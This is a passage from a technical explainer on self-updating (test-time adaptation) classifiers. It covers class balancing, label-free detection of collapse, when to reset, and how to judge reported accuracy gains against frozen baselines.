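2. Rescale each column so that each class has its intended share of the total, which is an equal share unless the operator specifies otherwise.

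The system rescales the rows one last time, uses the entries for the current images as training targets, and combines these targets with its usual training signal.

Suppose a model gives four images "dog" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, with "cat" getting the rest. Repeatedly adjusting the probabilities towards equal total shares for the two classes changes the "dog" probabilities to about 73%, 55%, 41% and 31%, so the last two targets become "cat". This probably removes two errors if two of the images do show cats, but it creates two if all four show dogs.

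The most direct test of EATA used streams in which the common classes and the degree of imbalance kept changing. Amar and Lindenbaum counted a run as collapsed if the model misclassified more than 95% of uncorrupted images afterwards.

| Updates | Method | Average error | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | EATA | 50.8% | 0 of 3 |
| Cautious | EATA with SCALAR | 49.6% | 0 of 3 |
| Fast | EATA | 77.0% | 4 of 8 |
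| Fast | EATA with SCALAR | 57.0% | 0 of 8 |

If balancing made no difference, all four collapses among these 16 fast runs would fall on the unbalanced side about 4% of the time. Tent also stopped collapsing when Amar and Lindenbaum added SCALAR, which strengthens the evidence. But they ran EATA without its penalty for changing important weights, so the experiment doesn't show how often the complete method would collapse.

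The fast updates used a step 60 times as large as the cautious updates did. Even with SCALAR, the fast updates produced more errors than the cautious updates did without it. An operator who sees signs of collapse should therefore try smaller steps first.

Amar and Lindenbaum compared equal targets with targets set to the true class mix, which an operator normally wouldn't know. They used the earlier stream in which a different set of 50 classes dominated each corruption.

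| Update speed | No balancing | Equal targets | True class mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Slow | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

Balancing at medium speed gave the lowest errors. At slow speed, where the model was already stable, balancing towards equal shares slightly raised the error.

Equal targets hurt accuracy more when most classes never appear. On the earlier stream with only 50 classes, the final error was 44.2% with cautious EATA, 48.7% with equal targets and 42.6% with the true mix. An operator could estimate the class mix by labelling a random sample of inputs, though Amar and Lindenbaum didn't test an estimated mix.

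SCALAR added no measurable time per update and about 10 MB of memory, but it needs enough recent predictions to reduce error. On balanced ImageNet-C, the error was 38.1% without SCALAR, 38.2% with a window of 512 predictions and 36.1% with 1,024.

### Detecting damage without labels

The variety of predicted classes is the easiest sign to monitor. Amar and Lindenbaum calculate the effective number of classes from p̄(y), the average probability the model has recently given to class y:

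C_eff = exp(−Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y))

C_eff is 1,000 if a model uses 1,000 classes equally, and 1 if it always predicts one class with certainty. A fall in C_eff is worrying only if the true mix of classes has stayed about the same. In the test above, each common class supplied 100 images and each rare class one. A perfect classifier would have a C_eff of about 124 on that stream, so an alarm set at 200 would go off even though nothing was wrong. The measure also misses errors that leave the class totals unchanged, such as swapping two equally common classes.

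A second approach estimates accuracy directly. Niu and colleagues cite AETTA, which does this without labels and can trigger a recovery when adaptation goes wrong. AETTA compares the model's answers with those it gives under dropout. With n inputs and K dropout runs, the basic estimate is

estimated accuracy = (number of dropout answers that match the normal answer) / (nK)

If 80% of the dropout answers match, the estimated accuracy is 80%. This assumes that answers matched by 80% of dropout runs are right 80% of the time. The assumption fails for a collapsed model, which gives the same answer in every run and would get an estimate of 100%. AETTA therefore raises its error estimate when the predictions concentrate on a few classes. This correction can underestimate a good model's accuracy if the stream contains only a few classes.

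Repeatedly checking any such measure makes a false alarm more likely, just as reusing a test makes a useless update more likely to pass. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream.

POEM, published in 2024, does this by betting that entropy has changed, with a running score like the one in *PACE*. The operator first saves the entropies of predictions made under normal conditions. For each new input, u is the share of saved entropies that are lower. Without a shift, u averages one half. The score starts at 1, and at each step the test multiplies it by

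1 + b(u − ½)

where b is a bet chosen before the input arrives. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is again at most 1 in 20. If b is 1 and every new prediction is more uncertain than 75% of the saved ones, the score passes 20 after 14 inputs. POEM also uses the result to guide adaptation, by moving the model's entropies towards their normal range instead of always pushing them down.

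A change in entropy shows that conditions or the model have changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen. The saved entropies must also represent normal conditions, and the test can miss new mistakes that the model makes with its usual confidence.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) aims at the error rate itself. It maintains a lower bound L_t on the current error that is designed to hold at every step of the stream, and raises an alarm when

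L_t > R₀ + tolerance

where R₀ is the error rate under normal conditions. Without labels, the method has to substitute something it can observe, such as the model's uncertainty. Niu and colleagues note that its control of false alarms depends on that substitute remaining informative about errors. Self-updating can weaken that connection, as the earlier calibration results showed. Labels for a random sample of inputs would remove this assumption.

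### Choosing when to reset

A reset removes useful learning along with the damage. If it comes too soon, the model spends most of its time relearning, and if it comes too late, the model stays damaged for too long. The tests on language models described earlier showed the same trade-off.

The best reset point depends on how the benefit of updating changes over time. Let g(t) be the updated model's accuracy minus that of the no-update baseline in the t-th period after a reset. If the operator resets after T periods, the average gain is

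G(T) = [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T)] / T

Continuing for another period raises the average only if the gain in that period is greater than G(T). The operator should therefore reset when the current gain falls below the average gain since the last reset. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| Period after reset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in this period | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 | −1 | −8 |
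| Average since reset | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Resetting after period four gives the highest average, 5.8 points. Waiting until period six, when the updated model does worse than the baseline, lowers the average to 4.3. If the gain keeps rising, an operator following the rule never resets.

The rule assumes that the gain rises and then falls, and that it follows a similar course after each reset. Measurements are noisy, so waiting for two low results in a row is safer unless the drop is severe.

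Measuring the gain requires some labels, but fewer than one might expect. The operator can run a frozen copy of the original model alongside the updated one and label a random sample of the inputs on which they disagree, since only those can reveal a difference. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of inputs. In a sample of 50 disagreements, the updated model is right 25 times, the frozen one 15 times, and neither is right in the other ten. The estimated gain is

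0.20 × (25 − 15) / 50 = 4 percentage points

with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Labelling 50 inputs from the whole stream would give a standard error of about 5.6 points, so sampling only disagreements gives the same precision with roughly a fifth of the labels.

If no labels will be available during use, the operator can use a labelled trial beforehand to choose a fixed interval. The trial should run the same data in several orders, because accuracy may start to decline much sooner in some orders than in others. The interval should be short enough for the orders in which it declines early.

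A reset has to restore everything the updates have affected. If the operator restores the model but not a damaged teacher, the teacher's pseudo-labels will pull the model back towards the same errors. The operator also needs to reset the running averages, the stored predictions and the training algorithm's record of recent gradients.

Instead of going back to the original weights, the operator can restore a later version that has passed a check on fresh labels. This keeps more of the useful learning, although it may also keep damage that the check missed. If conditions recur, the operator can save a separate adapter for each and reload it when that condition returns. Niu and colleagues describe several systems that keep separate modules in this way. Such a system must recognise the condition correctly, because loading the wrong adapter can also do harm.

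Alarms are best used to trigger a scheduled reset early. The lack of an alarm is a poor reason to delay a reset, because a model that is confidently wrong can still predict a normal-looking mix of classes and so set off none of the label-free checks.

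## Judging whether a reported gain is reliable

Papers on self-updating methods usually first report the change in average accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 labelled items twice, once with updates off and once with updates on. Updating corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 40 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rises by two percentage points, say from 80% to 82%.

As with the six held-back labels, only those 100 items help to show which version is better. The standard score for such paired results is

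z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

Chance alone would produce a gap this large 4.6% of the time by the usual approximation and 5.7% of the time by an exact calculation, so the result is borderline at the customary 5% threshold. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about zero to four points.

The same two-point gain can rest on much stronger or weaker evidence:

| Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | z |
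|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 4.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 2.0 |
| 200 | 180 | 2 points | 1.0 |

The two averages alone don't distinguish these cases. Even if the gain is real, the model in the middle row has lost 40 of the 800 answers it used to get right. If all 40 were in one class of 50 items, and the model used to get 45 of those right, its accuracy on that class would drop from 90% to 10% while its overall accuracy improved. Majority-vote training hid similar losses on individual mathematics problems. A paper should therefore report both counts, overall and for each class.

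The z-score also assumes that the items are independent, but one bad update can change hundreds of later answers. Evaluators need to repeat the whole run with different input orders and random seeds, and count each run as one observation. Suppose five runs gain 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2 points. The mean is still 2, but its 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9, regardless of how many items each run contained. The spread between runs also matters, as it did for the agent memories that ended either mostly true or mostly false.

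### A checklist

Before relying on a claim that a self-updating method is safe to use, look for these tests:

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Same model and inputs, with updates off | Updates that do no good, or do harm |
| Equal computing time | Gains that a frozen model could match with the same extra computing, or answers that come too late |
| A stream several times longer than the standard one | Damage that builds up slowly |
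| Several input orders and seeds | A result that depends on one lucky run |
| A changing class mix, with missing and unknown classes | A hidden assumption that all classes are equally common |
| A retest on the original kind of data | Forgetting and collapse |
| Settings chosen without the test labels | A gain that an operator couldn't reproduce |
| Corrected and spoiled answers, by class | Losses that the average hides |

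### Beating a frozen model on equal terms

A model that updates itself can score lower than a frozen copy, even with ideal settings. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared seven updating methods on five image datasets. On DomainNet-126, which shows the same kinds of object in different visual styles, the model scored 54.7% without updates. Tent reached 52.2%, SAR 52.8% and EATA 54.4%, although the researchers had used the test labels to pick the best settings for each. Only one of the seven, AdaContrast, beat the frozen model, with 56.5%.

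Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, compared a frozen model with four adaptation methods on 675 simulated streams of corrupted images. The frozen model was the best choice on about half of them. On driving streams, Sojka (2023), in *AR TTA*, found that existing adaptation methods did significantly worse than a frozen model.

The baseline's own score also needs checking. MarsTSC's two tables gave no-update scores 18 points apart for the same dataset.

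A fair baseline should use as much computation as the updating model. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reran 15 methods for vision-language models under one protocol. One early method, TPT, makes 64 altered views of each image and uses them to adjust the text prompt. Another, ZERO, uses the same kind of views but leaves the model unchanged and takes a vote among the most confident predictions. The table shows average accuracy with CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text.

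| Datasets | No updates | TPT | ZERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of ImageNet | 44.2% | 47.2% | 47.5% |
| Ten specialised datasets | 55.8% | 57.8% | 55.8% |

Voting alone matched the gain from updating on the ImageNet datasets, but on the specialised datasets updating added two points that voting didn't. None of the six newer single-image methods in that comparison beat TPT on the specialised datasets.

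Updating also takes time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured how long nine methods took per batch of images, then simulated deadlines, impatient users and fixed time budgets. Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of 15 types of corruption. In the timed tests, it came first in 29 of 240 and did worse than the frozen model in 79.

If a system answers only a share α of the inputs before the deadline, it beats a frozen model with accuracy a₀ only if its accuracy on those inputs exceeds a₀/α. In the strictest test, batches arrived as fast as the frozen model could process them. ETA answered 41% of the batches and got 45.6% of the images in them right, which is 18.7% of all images, compared with 18.2% for the frozen model. Recomputing the normalisation statistics, which takes little extra time, scored 30.8%.

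Stopping updates early can leave a model less accurate than never updating it. When a one-second limit on updating ran out, the system froze the model. Five of the six methods that train weights then fell to 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes, because their running averages of the normalisation statistics hadn't settled. The sixth had kept the statistics from training and scored 32.2%. An operator who plans to stop updates partway through should also test the frozen model.

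### Longer streams and different orders

Unsafe settings can look excellent after a single pass through the test data. Cygert and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted images in 100 classes, using the settings that had worked best on ImageNet-C. Accuracy on one pass was 59.6%, close to the 60.2% achieved with the best settings for CIFAR-100-C. When they repeated the images ten times, accuracy with the ImageNet-C settings fell to 28.7%, below the frozen model's 53.6%, while the best settings for CIFAR-100-C still gave 60.4%.

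Whether a model should update at all can depend on the order of its inputs. Jhawar and Wang built pairs of streams from the same images, with one stream shuffled and the other keeping related images close together. The best of the five options differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126.

*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tent raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite images by 3.5 points when the classes were fairly well mixed, but lowered it by 11.3 points when the classes arrived one after another. Averaged over all eleven datasets, Tent's effect changed only from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 0.7, so the large loss on satellite images barely shows in the average.

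### Changing the class mix

For a long time, few-shot benchmarks gave every class the same number of unlabelled images. According to *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022), they also assumed that the classes in the unlabelled set were known beforehand and exactly matched those in the labelled set. A method could use these regularities without anyone noticing.

PT-MAP had the best published results when Veilleux and colleagues tested it. With five labels per class, randomizing the class sizes cut its miniImageNet score from 85.3% to 67.1%, below SimpleShot's 80.1%.

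Zanella and colleagues found the same weakness in methods for vision-language models. The table shows the change in CLIP's average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Classes present | Images per batch | TransCLIP | EM-Dirichlet | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 64 | −26.3 | +3.3 | +5.1 |
| 5–25 | 64 | −22.5 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| 5–25 | 1,000 | −8.7 | −0.8 | +4.4 |
| 25–50 | 1,000 | −3.3 | −20.0 | +4.5 |
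| All | Whole dataset | +5.1 | −35.7 | +4.7 |

A test with every class present would favour TransCLIP, and a test with only a few classes would favour EM-Dirichlet. Each method does serious harm in the conditions that favour the other. Both process each batch separately, so this harm occurs even without errors compounding from one batch to the next.

StatA, which Zanella and colleagues designed themselves, holds each class close to its text description until enough images support a change. If the model assigns n images to a class, the new class average is

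[n/(n + 1)] × (average of those images) + [1/(n + 1)] × (text description)

A class with no images stays where it was, and one with a single image moves halfway. StatA still lowered accuracy on some individual datasets.

Streams can also contain objects from classes the model wasn't trained to recognize. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found that even methods built for such streams let some of these inputs into their updates.

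### Choosing settings without labels

Every self-updating method has settings, such as a learning rate or a confidence threshold. Researchers can try several values and report the one that scores best on the test labels, but an operator without labels can't choose values this way.

This practice also inflates the reported gain. In the opening example, the standard error of the gain is one point. If someone tried 16 useless settings with unrelated errors and kept the best, that setting would show a gain of about 1.8 points on average, which is nearly as large as the example's two-point gain.

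Cygert and colleagues measured how much the method of choosing settings affects accuracy. They tried 8 combinations of settings for Tent and 16 each for EATA and SAR. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 18.0%.

| Settings with the | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on all test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% |
| Best score on 100 random test labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 30.9% |
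| Best score on the original kind of data | 28.0% | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Best score on another dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 28.7% |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.4% |

EATA's gain over the frozen model shrank from 18.0 points to 14.3 with 100 labels and 10.9 with original data. With settings from another dataset, EATA did worse than the frozen model and trailed Tent by 16.5 points, although it had led Tent by 4.6 with full test labels. Choosing settings by lowest entropy worked very badly for all three, because a collapsed model makes very confident predictions.

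Across all five datasets, a hundred labels from the new conditions were enough to choose a setting within one point of the best in 20 of 30 combinations of method and dataset. Without any such labels, only a retest on the original kind of data clearly separated working settings from collapsed ones for EATA, though it usually missed the best setting. A small drop in performance on the original kind of data isn't necessarily a fault, as the sensor example showed.

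*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that results for outlining structures in medical images also depend heavily on the learning rate and the number of update steps. Signals for choosing these settings without labels varied too much between medical centres to be dependable.

Better selection rules can't fully solve this problem. Jhawar and Wang prove that if two situations produce identical unlabelled evidence but call for different choices, any rule based on that evidence will be wrong at least half the time on average. In the worked example with two classes, a higher average reading could mean that the sensor is faulty or that the second class has become more common, and the boundary should move to the new average only if the sensor is faulty. Wang and colleagues note a similar limit for majority votes.

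More detailed evidence can sometimes separate such cases. Jhawar and Wang gave a selection rule eleven numbers describing how the frozen model's predictions changed along the stream. On DomainNet-126, the rule's choices were on average only 0.03 points worse than the best possible choices. But in a separate test on randomly generated CIFAR-100-C streams, a larger set of order-based measurements no longer outperformed a rule that ignored order.

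Batch size matters too. For two equally common classes, Jhawar and Wang show that recentring the boundary on a batch of n inputs beats leaving it alone only if the shift exceeds roughly

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

where μ is half the distance between the class averages and σ is the spread within each class. In the worked example both equal 1, so correcting a sensor shift of 0.5 takes about eight readings. A gain measured with batches of 64 may vanish for an operator who has to update after every input.

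### Other losses behind a good average

The method with the highest accuracy can have the least trustworthy confidence. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on the ten specialised datasets, ECALP raised CLIP's accuracy from 55.8% to 59.4%, more than any other method, but it also raised the calibration error from 5.7% to 32.2%. After such an update, a system that sends uncertain cases to a person would miss many of the model's mistakes.

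Sheng and colleagues also mixed in images subtly altered to fool the model. One version of DMN, which stores features from past images, fell from 57.5% to 55.6% accuracy on the unaltered images, slightly below unadapted CLIP. On satellite images alone, it fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, compared with 23.1% for CLIP. The researchers suspect that some methods stored the altered images in memory, which distorted their class prototypes.

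A gain may not carry over to another starting model either. DPE raised ordinary CLIP's average accuracy by 1.8 points. But on a version of CLIP trained to resist altered images, it cut the average from 36.2% to 18.2%, and accuracy on pet breeds fell from 76.0% to 2.8%.

### Evidence from real use

These results come from benchmarks and simulated streams, not from self-updating systems in everyday use. Sreeram and colleagues measured real processing times, but they simulated the deadlines and the users. Sojka wrote in 2023 that most tests used artificial shifts or fairly short sequences, so no one knew how the methods would behave on unlimited real streams.

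An operator can begin to fill this gap with a shadow trial. The frozen model answers users while a hidden copy updates itself on the same inputs, and people label a sample of the cases where the two disagree, as they would when deciding on a reset. The trial report should state how long the trial ran, how many updates and resets took place, how many wrong answers the hidden copy corrected, and how many correct answers it made wrong. A shadow trial can't show how people would react to the updated answers, and their reactions may change the data that arrive next. The operator therefore needs to keep running the frozen model and labelling disagreements after the updated model goes live.
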